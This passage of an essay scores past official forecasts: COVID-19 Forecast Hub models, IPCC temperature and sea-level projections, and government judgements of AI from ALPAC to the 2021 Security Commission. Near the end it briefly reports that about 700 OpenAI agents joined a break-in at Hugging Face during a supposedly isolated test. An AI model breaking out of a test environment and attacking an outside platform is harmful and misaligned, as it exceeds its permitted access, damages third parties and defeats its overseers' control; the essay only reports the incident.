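Suppose a team gives 40 to 60 deaths as its 50% range, and 30 people die. The width of the range is 20. The outcome is 10 below the range, so the penalty is 4 × 10 = 40, and the total is 60. A more cautious team that gave 20 to 80 would have no penalty but a width of 60, so it would get the same score. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better. The full score is a weighted average over all the ranges and the middle estimate.

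The Hub also published two forecasts of its own. The baseline took the previous week's figure as its middle estimate, with a spread based on past weekly changes. The ensemble at first averaged the teams' submissions, but from July 2020 it took their median at each of the 23 points, which kept one extreme model from pulling the result away from the others.

### What the scores showed

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks. The ensemble, which combined forecasts from individual models, had 39% less error than the baseline, the best result of any model, and was the only one to beat the baseline in every location. Its 95% ranges contained the observed value 90% of the time. It made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was seldom far wrong. That is more useful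 to an official who cannot know in advance which model will do well that week.

Several individual models were badly overconfident. The model from IHME, the research centre whose death estimates appeared in the tests of preparedness ratings, gave 95% ranges that contained the true value only 59% of the time. Nine models did no better than a baseline that assumed next week would be like this one.

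Accuracy fell quickly with horizon. Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those for one week ahead. Only two teams consistently forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors were roughly three to four times as large as at one week. The baseline's error grew even faster, and the number of models that beat it on average rose from 11 at one week to 19 at four weeks. A forecast can therefore be more useful compared with the baseline at a longer horizon, even though it is less accurate.

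The models did worst when the epidemic changed direction. Their forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling, as if each week's trend would continue. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges included the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time. Cramer and colleagues, citing Lerch and colleagues, warn against judging models only on periods when the trend changes.

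Forecasts of cases were much less reliable than forecasts of deaths. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and 11 for the nation, though their abstract states that most case forecasts beat the baseline. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the share of 95% ranges that contained the actual number of cases fell below half. The teams could not reliably forecast that a wave was about to start, which would have been the most helpful forecast. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow reported cases by a few weeks, and nothing gave an equally clear early signal of cases.

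The same pattern appeared in Germany and Poland. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that combined forecasts of deaths clearly beat a no-change rule, but forecasts of cases three and four weeks ahead did not. The researchers registered their evaluation plan beforehand, which kept them from choosing a flattering test afterward.

Because of the poor scores, the Hub dropped case forecasts more than one week ahead and hospital forecasts more than 14 days ahead from its main ensemble in September 2021. The scores also led CDC to stop publishing case forecasts altogether on 22 December 2021. The last published set, made as Omicron spread, had the worst scores of all. None of the bodies in the earlier cases withdrew a forecast because it had scored badly, and few kept the scores needed to make that decision.

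### The Hub in 2025 and 2026

CDC continued to forecast COVID-19 after the emergency, but more modestly. It now forecasts hospital admissions, not cases, about two weeks ahead, so anyone can check a forecast within weeks. In August 2025, CDC's *COVID-19 Hospital Admissions Forecast* (2025) predicted about 6,000 admissions for the week ending 9 August, with a likely range of 3,000 to 8,000. The latest count was 4,700, so the range allowed for a fall as well as a rise.

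According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, the Hub began accepting forecasts of the share of emergency-department visits due to COVID-19 in June 2025, and CDC added them to its published forecasts in February 2026. CDC has run FluSight, a similar project for influenza, since 2013. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 11, 2026* (2026) covers only the current week and the next two. A third hub forecasts respiratory syncytial virus, another common winter infection. ACCIDDA includes the combined forecasts from all three hubs in its regional reports.

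Official forecasts still have familiar weaknesses. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that in 2022–23 the combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the true value 86% of the time one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. The ranges did worse when hospital admissions were changing quickly. The forecasts also depend on hospitals reporting their data. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2025), which the agency was still updating in October 2026, warns that low reporting in some states could make the forecasts less valid.

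CDC still relies on judgement to forecast a whole season. In August 2025 it expected the combined winter peak of hospital admissions for COVID-19, flu and RSV to be within 20% of the previous year's (Moura, 2025, *CDC projects hospitalization burden for 2025–2026 respiratory season*). The margin makes this forecast easy to check, unlike PCAST's scenario. But CDC described its confidence as "low to moderate", and nobody can calculate a Brier score without a numerical probability.

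The forecasts from PCAST, CDC's Ebola team and the Hub ranged from one week to about five months ahead. PCAST published a scenario without probabilities, and its lowest figure for deaths was 2.4 times too high. PCAST does not seem to have checked the scenario. CDC's Ebola team published a conditional projection that, after four months, was 28 times too high for Liberia but 19% too low for Sierra Leone. CDC compared the projection with the outcome within four months. The Hub collected forecasts with probabilities, and its combined forecast of deaths had 39% less error than a rule that assumed no change. Its models tended to be too low in rising waves and too high in falling ones. The Hub's organisers evaluated its forecasts throughout and published the results.

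## Climate projections of the IPCC

Some climate projections were still roughly right thirty years later, unlike the CDC's Ebola projection for Liberia, and the IPCC presented several of them to governments. The IPCC does little research of its own. Volunteer scientists from many countries review published work and write its assessment reports, which appear every five to eight years. The first came out in 1990, so we can now compare its projections with 35 years of temperature records.

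### From emissions to degrees

An IPCC temperature projection has four steps. The first is an emissions scenario, which sets out how much carbon dioxide, methane and other gases people will release. Modellers then estimate how much of each gas will stay in the air after natural processes have removed some of it. Next, they use these concentrations to calculate the radiative forcing, the extra energy that the planet retains, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Finally, a climate model calculates the warming that this forcing causes. The most important number in this last step is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles.

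In 1990 the IPCC used four emissions scenarios. In "Business-as-Usual", governments did little or nothing to limit emissions, and in the other three they imposed progressively stricter controls. The IPCC ran a simple climate model calibrated against more complex ones. Most of the complex models gave a climate sensitivity of about 4°C, but the IPCC used 2.5°C because some newer models and the warming observed by then suggested a lower value. A projection using 4°C would have had a larger error.

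The IPCC's 1990 *Policymakers Summary* projected that under its Business-as-Usual scenario the world would warm by 0.3°C per decade over the next century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C, and would be about 1°C warmer in 2025 than in 1990. The range covered only the uncertainty in the last of the four calculations, so actual warming could fall outside it if the emissions assumptions were wrong.

### Scenarios without odds

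The IPCC often gives probabilities for how the climate will respond to a given set of emissions, but generally not for the emissions themselves. *Chapter 1* of its 2021 report on climate science explains that emissions depend on people's collective choices, which are a different kind of uncertainty from gaps in the physics. Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* traces the rules for scenarios partly to the IPCC's position between science and policy. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and it would be awkward for them to approve a probability that they will miss their own emissions pledges.

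The IPCC has not kept strictly to this rule. In the same 2021 chapter, it called the likelihood of its highest-emission scenarios low. Pielke, in *How to Understand the New IPCC Report*, welcomed this statement but found it hard to reconcile with the claim to assign no likelihoods.

The best-known of these scenarios, RCP8.5, shows how a scenario without a stated probability can be misread. Its designers chose it around 2010 to represent about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, explains that many scientists nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", partly because of poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

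In 2026 the researchers preparing scenarios for the next IPCC report dropped scenarios with emissions that high because they "have become implausible", according to Eos's *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. This removed an assumption about coal, oil and gas. It gave no reason to doubt the climate models' response to a given amount of emissions, though President Trump announced that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong.

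The new middle scenario, which follows current policies, leads to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, about 1.7°C less than RCP8.5. If emissions follow that path, there is a 90% chance of warming between 2.1°C and 3.7°C, but this probability does not account for the chance that emissions take another path. The range of scenarios has also narrowed at the bottom, since even the lowest no longer keeps warming under 1.5°C throughout the century, according to WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*. Actual carbon dioxide emissions in recent decades stayed near the middle of the IPCC's successive ranges, so the ranges were a better guide than their top edge, which people often read as the likely future.

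### Seventeen old projections

The most thorough test of the temperature projections is the study by Hausfather and colleagues described earlier, which found that 10 of 17 projections, as published, were consistent with observations, and 14 were after a correction for forcing. The 17 comprised 14 projections from 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, and the main projections from the IPCC's reports of 1990, 1996 and 2001. The study used only the years after each projection was made, because modellers can adjust a model until it matches the past. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

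Of the seven that failed as published, four had projected too much warming and three too little. Hausfather and colleagues then compared how strongly temperature responded to forcing in each projection and in reality:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in W/m², from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is in degrees per doubling. Five projections that had failed the earlier test passed this one, but one that had passed the earlier test failed this one.

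The table gives the skill scores for some of the projections, measured against a forecast of no warming. It includes the IPCC's 2007 projection, which Hausfather and colleagues left out of the count of 17 because ten years was too short a test.

| Projection | Years tested | Skill as published | Skill of the response to forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
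| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC, 1996 | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2007–2017 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 18 | | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average skill did not improve, even though more projections passed. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made them respond too strongly, but they also left out every gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled. Mitchell's projection had nearly the best published score but failed the second test.

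The study is weaker evidence about the IPCC than its headline suggests. Only three of the 17 projections were the IPCC's, and three others came from a single 1988 paper. Projections also pass more easily when the test period is short and noisy, because the confidence interval is wide. One of the four researchers works at the NASA institute that built the 1988 model, although the team published its data and code.

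### The 1990 projection, step by step

*Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026) gives a trend of 0.205°C per decade in two of the main temperature records. Spencer is a long-standing critic of climate models, so he has no reason to make them look accurate. Over 35 years, that trend amounts to about 0.7°C. The IPCC projected 1°C, which was about 40% too high. The observed rate is at the bottom of the IPCC's range.

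The second step replaces the projected forcing with the actual forcing. The IPCC projected a rise of 1.6 W/m² between 1990 and 2017, but forcing rose by only 1.1 W/m².

| | Projected in 1990 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in forcing, 1990–2017 | 1.6 W/m² | 1.1 W/m² |
| Warming, 1990–2025, as published | 1.0°C | about 0.7°C |
| Warming, 1990–2025, with actual forcing | 1.0 × 1.1 / 1.6 = 0.69°C | about 0.7°C |

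The near-perfect match is partly luck, because the forcing figures stop in 2017 and the temperature trend starts in 1979, but it agrees with the formal result, in which the skill score rose from 0.63 to 0.86. Most of the error came from the IPCC's assumptions about greenhouse gases. Governments made similar errors. When the IPCC added up their forecasts of their carbon dioxide and methane emissions to 2025, the total was 10–20% higher than in the Business-as-Usual scenario.

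How accurate the projection looked also depended on when people checked it. About fifteen years ago, Skeptical Science, a website that answers critics of climate science, did a similar calculation. Its corrected projection was 0.20°C per decade, which still looked somewhat too high because the world had warmed by only 0.15 ± 0.08°C per decade since 1990. Warming has since caught up with the corrected projection.

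One headline projection was less accurate. In 1990, the IPCC projected that the world in 2025 would be about 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, but the actual figure was 1.44°C, according to Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*. About half of the error came from the starting point. The IPCC's figures implied 1°C of warming by 1990, but the same report put measured warming over the previous century at 0.3°C to 0.6°C.

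A forecaster in 1990 who extended the previous century's trend would have expected only 0.1°C to 0.2°C of further warming by 2025, a much less accurate forecast than the IPCC's. Extending the faster warming since about 1975 would have been more accurate than the IPCC's projection. But nobody in 1990 could tell from the temperatures alone that those fifteen years were the start of a trend, so the main reason to expect the warming to continue was physics. The IPCC itself said that natural variation might explain most of the warming so far.

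### The record-warm years

The years 2023 to 2025 were the three warmest on record, and together they averaged more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, according to Inside Climate News' *New Climate Reports Show 'Unprecedented Run of Global Heat'*. Even with this heat, Hausfather reports that the temperature in 2025 was nearly identical to the central estimate in the IPCC's latest assessment. RealClimate's *2025 Updates* (2026), which compares models with observations, reports that the overall result was similar to the year before.

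The match for 2025 is weak evidence, since the IPCC published that estimate only four years earlier. The match also depends on the choice of year, because El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, had faded by 2025. The global temperature in 2024, a hotter year, was above the central estimate.

Two slightly older projections look a little low, though it is too early to score either. In 2013 the IPCC expected the average global temperature for 2016–2035 to be 0.3°C to 0.7°C above that of 1986–2005. The year 2025, in the middle of that period, was about 0.75°C above the 1986–2005 average. In 2018 the IPCC said that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. The Guardian reports that the European Union's climate agency now thinks the long-term average could pass 1.5°C before 2030.

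### Sea level, ice and the upper air

The IPCC's record on sea level is less consistent. In 1990 it projected a rise of about 6 cm per decade, with a range of 3 to 10 cm. The central figure was about twice the observed rate, which satellites have measured at about 3 cm per decade since the early 1990s. The 1996 report was much closer. It projected a rise of almost 8 cm over thirty years, compared with 9 cm observed, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, it must have overestimated the other contributions by more than 1 cm. The projections in the 2001 and 2007 reports were too low.

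In the more recent *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo tests the projections in the 2013 report and finds agreement over 96% of the ocean's area, using 90% ranges. The errors go in both directions.

Climate models also underestimated the loss of Arctic summer ice. The models prepared for the 2007 report lost ice much more slowly than the Arctic did, where September ice has shrunk by about 13% per decade since 1979. High above the tropics, where the models show the strongest warming, they seem to have overestimated it. Spencer (2026), in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, calls the gap between models and measurements an "epic" failure. The IPCC accepts that marked differences remain, but the satellite records also disagree with one another, so the size of the error is hard to establish.

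### Does consensus make the IPCC cautious?

Some critics think the IPCC's procedures push it towards understatement. For the 2021 report, experts and governments reviewed three drafts and sent more than 70,000 comments, and government delegates then spent two weeks agreeing on the summary line by line, according to Carbon Brief's *The IPCC's sixth assessment report on climate science*. The resulting wording is likely to be something nobody strongly opposes. The historian Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that scientists' habits of restraint also lead them to err on the side of least drama.

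The low projections for sea level and Arctic ice fit this claim, but the temperature projections do not. Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic error in either direction, and the 1990 projection was too high. The 1990 report had warned that warming would probably exceed its estimates, because they left out ways in which a warmer world releases more greenhouse gas.

Missing knowledge explains the sea-level errors at least as well as caution does. Until the early 2000s, researchers did not have enough data to tell whether the polar ice sheets were growing or shrinking, and in 1990 the IPCC expected their effect over the next century to be small. Consensus may have made the errors worse, because a group that can't agree on a number tends to leave it out, which amounts to counting it as zero in the total. It is therefore plausible that the IPCC leans cautious on ice and sea level, but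 the claim is unsupported for global temperature.

### What made the projections work

The physics behind the IPCC's projections was well understood. An American review in 1979 put climate sensitivity at about 3°C, and the IPCC's likely range today is 2.5°C to 4.0°C. AI has no comparable number, although researchers have found regular trends linking computing power to test scores. They can't derive these trends from a deeper theory, or say when a given score will mean that a system can do a job.

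The climate also changes slowly, because the oceans take decades to warm and carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, so a wrong assumption about emissions makes little difference to the temperature for about the first twenty years. AI systems can change greatly in one year, and a forecaster who misjudges next year's investment may be wrong almost immediately.

Temperature projections are also easy to score because independent datasets agree closely, as eight did for 2025. AI forecasts are harder to score because researchers keep replacing the tests as systems master them.

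In 1990 the IPCC also kept its emissions assumptions separate from its climate model and published both, so others could later find out which had failed. AI forecasters could likewise state how much computing power and money they assume, although the separation would be less clean because AI systems can help build their successors.

The IPCC publishes conditional projections that extend to 2100 and beyond, and at most 35 years of them can be checked so far. Its 1990 temperature projection was about 40% too high as published, but close to correct when recalculated with the actual forcing. Its temperature projections have not been consistently too high or too low, while its 1990 sea-level projection was too high and its later ones were mostly too low. The IPCC reviewed its earlier projections in its 2013 and 2021 reports, and in 2021 it had only "medium confidence" that its past temperature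 projections agreed with observations.

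## Government judgements of AI, 1966 to 2021

Governments had nothing like the physics behind the IPCC's temperature projections for forecasting AI, so they asked a panel or one eminent scientist and usually got a qualitative answer. The American report of 1966 and the British report of 1973 were written for governments deciding whether to keep funding research. By the three American reports of 2016 to 2021, companies had taken the lead, and officials wanted to know how much to worry about what those companies were building.

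### Machine translation in 1966

In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. The three agencies had paid for research on machine translation for about a decade, mostly to translate Russian scientific papers into English. Two of the committee's members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

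ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as turning computer-readable text into a useful translation without a human translator or editor. By that definition, nobody had ever machine-translated general scientific writing. After eight years of work, researchers at Georgetown University still needed people to correct the output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary human translation. In a test on physics papers, readers of uncorrected machine output were 21% slower and understood 29% less than readers of a human translation. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

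ALPAC's description was unfair in one respect. The committee printed clumsy samples from four recent systems beside smooth sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older sentences were easier to read. Hutchins (1996) objects in *ALPAC* that the 1954 program could handle only a small set of prepared sentences, while the later systems had to translate whatever text they were given.

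ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and thought quick success "very unlikely". It gave no date. It quoted Victor Yngve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was sure that fully automatic translation would come some day but thought it "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the knowledge it required. He believed a machine would first have to understand what it was translating.

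ALPAC's forecast held for at least a generation. Prószéky, in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, dates the change in machine translation to the 1990s, when researchers gained access to large collections of text. Even in 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, said that automated translation had become usable only in the last several years and was by no means fully fluent. The weak point in the forecast is the word "useful". A nuclear laboratory in Tennessee and another in Italy were already running the Georgetown system, so some readers presumably found rough output better than none.

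Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American support for machine translation for about twenty years and made an interest in the subject almost shameful. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects. ALPAC had not wanted to stop all research on computers and language, but Academy officials worried before publication that people would read the report that way. They added a letter with an estimate by ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, that such research deserved $2.5 to $3 million a year. The letter made little difference to the report's reputation. Language Log's *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* notes that people mainly remember the negative verdict on machine translation.

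The funding cut probably did not make the forecast come true, because research continued in Europe and Japan, and nobody there produced fluent translation of general text in the following decades either. Several American projects had also ended before the report came out. Defenders of the research have a stronger objection to the report's scope. Hutchins points out that ALPAC considered only what American scientists and agencies needed, which was mostly English translations of Russian papers, and ignored the growing demand from international business. Pierce also came close to naming the eventual solution when he wrote that small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive" and that researchers would make progress only with large enough dictionaries, grammars and collections of text.

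### The Lighthill report

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent view of AI. Researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) found that Lighthill charged for 39 days of work and that the council had steered him beforehand. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes this as "quite a strong steer" about what the council expected him to find. The council published his report with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

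Lighthill approved of two kinds of AI research, practical automation and computer models of the brain. He condemned the work in between, which he called "building robots". This work aimed to find general methods of problem solving, and included programs that played chess or moved imaginary blocks around a table. He blamed its poor results on the combinatorial explosion, the same obstacle that the Office of Technology Assessment described in 1985. His account was largely accurate for 1972. Programs worked only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject, and the best chess programs played at the level of a good club amateur.

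Lighthill's main forecast, which proved correct, was that nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. He attributed this view to people who had studied the field, and he clearly agreed with them. Other scientists had written to him, wrongly predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000.

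He also expected AI to break up over the next 25 years, with each branch joining the field that used it and general research losing first prestige and then money. He was partly right. Vision, speech and robotics became separate specialities, and the National Science and Technology Council dates AI's recovery to the late 1990s, when researchers concentrated more on such sub-problems. But AI was never absorbed into engineering and psychology.

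Lighthill did worst when he assumed that the limits of current methods would last. He thought handwriting "completely out of reach" of machines, and he thought learning could help a computer recognise speech only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. By 1997, banks were using programs that had learned to read handwritten cheques, and shops sold dictation software that could recognise tens of thousands of words. To his credit, he refused to forecast beyond 2000 because he thought the period after that too uncertain.

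The researchers he criticised had a good case. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, replied in the same volume that the work in the middle was basic research with its own aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, by John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named the field, makes the same point. But McCarthy admitted that AI had been "only moderately successful", and he asked colleagues with grand new schemes to express their hopes more cautiously. He also thought that one of these general schemes would probably work eventually. Something of the kind did happen about fifty years later, with methods quite unlike the ones he was discussing.

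According to the overview published with the archived report, Lighthill caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. He had predicted that general research would lose its funding, but he did so in a report to the council that provided the funding, so this part of his forecast cannot be scored in Britain. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". The United States is a fairer test because the British council did not control American budgets. Researchers there did not build a general learning system before 2000 either.

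### "At least decades"

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council published a report on AI for President Obama's White House. The report distinguished narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, from general AI, a future system that would behave "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". It said the consensus of private-sector experts was that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", and that the council's technology committee agreed. The covering letter called general AI "very unlikely" in the next 20 years.

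"Decades" means at least two, so both statements point to October 2036 at the earliest. The letter is more useful because it gives a date and something like a probability. On the scale that American intelligence agencies use, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, though the Council did not say it was using this scale. A 10% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.01 if there is no general AI by the date the letter gives, and 0.81 if there is.

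The Council's own evidence did not support so much confidence. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Those researchers could hardly have thought it very unlikely by 2036 unless they placed nearly all of that probability in the last four years. A footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away, which is wide for a consensus view. Another cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip.

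The Council concluded that fears of superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy", for two reasons. It expected such machines to be a long way off, and it thought the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI and to pay for research on longer-term ones.

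The second argument is stronger because it would hold even if the predicted date were wrong. But it requires that preparing for general AI involve nothing beyond preparing for narrow AI. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) called for two measures that narrow AI alone would not require: a public right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and a government effort to detect powerful systems, like the one for nuclear weapons. He thought the Council had played down AI to avoid alarming people. He expected machines to converse as well as people do and to become constant companions, much as chatbots now are for many people.

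Hibbard was in a minority. Bundy, an Edinburgh AI researcher, praised the Council for "a note of sanity" in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), and saw no sign that progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future. MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reprints some of the comments the White House received in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. In one, the main American association of AI researchers wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. In another, a second professional society put it decades away, if it ever came. Obama spoke of "three decades, five decades". MIRI still called the outcome "very promising", because the Council had recommended research on long-term risks.

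### Ten years later

The Council asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching, and published three kinds of milestone with examples. The milestones are the easiest part of the report to check.

| Milestone | The Council's example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, loosely structured tasks | A robot that does all routine housework as well as a person | Not reached |
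| One method for work that used to need several | A single method that covers a larger range of applications | Reached: one kind of neural network handles text, images, sound and computer code |
| Transfer of learning between tasks | A model trained on English to Spanish that picks up Chinese to French, or Russian poetry, much faster | Reached: one model translates between dozens of languages and writes poems in them |

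The two milestones that depend only on software came within ten years. The Council recommended that officials update the list as the field advanced, but they don't seem to have published a new version. The Council also warned that monitoring would get harder if competition made companies more secretive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an outside evaluator, reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

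The strongest evidence that general AI is close comes from mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the website LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The progress seems to involve more than speed. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, as saying that the AI's proof introduced a completely new construction.

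The best evidence on the other side is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level in one task, though, which was analysing a data centre.

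One explanation for the contrast is that a proof is easy to check. A model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that passes, whereas nobody can check a research report that way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task. But AI is also getting better at some open-ended work. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for AI research, another program ran them, and Opus drew conclusions from the results. Opus used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert.

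Whether general AI already exists depends on what the Council meant by "a person". If it meant a skilled professional in every field, Epoch's results show that it does not. If it meant an ordinary adult, Epoch's test is much too hard, because most adults could not do the work of a research analyst. A fairer test for that reading is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. According to the test's organisers, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. That is close to general AI but still short of it, so the Council's forecast has not failed yet.

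The forecast has ten years left, so it is too early to judge. Even if general AI arrives in 2030, that alone would not refute a 10% forecast. The letter's other forecast, that machines would exceed human performance on more and more tasks, was right. The Council's claim that building outwards from narrow AI had made little progress was fair in 2016 but a poor guide to the future, because today's broad systems grew out of one narrow task, predicting the next word. Few forecasters would now call general AI by 2036 "very unlikely", so anyone still relying on the advice based on that phrase should reconsider it. Nobody can yet say whether the advice did harm, because that depends on what a better-prepared government would have done differently.

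### JASON and the Security Commission

Three months after the Council, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) reported "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It also said that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, "may" affect general AI only modestly. The first statement was about the present, and most researchers would have agreed with it. The second cannot be checked because of the word "may", but it would have misled readers, since the most general systems of 2026 all rely on deep learning. Five months after JASON's report, researchers at Google published the network design behind most of those systems.

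JASON was plainly wrong when it wrote that deep learning had made self-driving vehicles practical and that policy now limited them more than technology did. Arizona let companies run cars with nobody at the wheel in 2018, but Waymo, the leading company, did not offer such rides to the general public there until October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area, because the technology was not ready. JASON's warning that deep learning was weak on reliability and accountability was much more accurate, and it contradicts the confidence about cars in the same summary.

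The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. Its best-known forecast was that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade if current trends did not change. The trends did change when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a step in the direction the Commission had urged. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. This doesn't show that the Commission was wrong, because its forecast assumed that trends would continue, and they changed partly through its own influence. The Commission also didn't define leadership, and a country can lead in models but trail in factories or robots.

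The Commission's warning that AI would speed up and automate cyberattacks was more accurate. According to METR, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 during what was supposed to be an isolated test.

### Whose forecasts were they?

ALPAC formed its own view by hearing evidence from researchers, commissioning tests and comparing costs, though none of this was much help in judging the distant future. Lighthill also gave his own opinion, and said so. The Council and JASON mostly passed on what AI researchers thought, and they drew on the same people. Both cited a 2016 report by a Stanford University panel of prominent researchers, and JASON quoted its reassurance about general AI at length. Where the Council and JASON agree, their two reports are therefore not much better evidence than one.

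Even so, the Council could have reported that experts' estimates ranged from 2030 to never, and that half of the experts in one survey gave at least even odds by 2040. Instead, it endorsed the most reassuring summary.

Expert opinion has a mixed record. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The scientists who wrote to Lighthill in 1972 also expected progress far too early. By 2016 researchers had learned to distrust such claims, and the Council cited the history of excessive optimism as a reason for caution. Researchers may have started correcting for that optimism just as it stopped being the problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, found that researchers expected AI to write a high-school essay by 2026, but chatbots were doing it by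 the end of 2022. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When Grace's team asked again in 2023, the date was 2047. Japan's experts were also too cautious about conversational AI in 2019.

The table gives a verdict on the main statements.

| Year | Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | No useful machine translation in prospect | Right |
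| 1973 | No general learning system with broad knowledge before 2000 | Right |
| 1973 | AI splits up within 25 years and general research loses its funding | Partly right, with help from the report itself in Britain |
| 1973 | Learning helps speech recognition only with tiny vocabularies | Wrong |
| 2016 | Machines outdo people at more and more tasks | Right |
| 2016 | General AI "very unlikely" before October 2036 | Too early to say |
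| 2017 | Deep learning "may" matter only modestly for general AI | Cannot be checked |
| 2017 | Policy limits self-driving cars more than technology does | Wrong |
| 2021 | China could lead in AI by 2031 if trends do not change | Cannot be checked |
| 2021 | AI speeds up and automates cyberattacks | Right |

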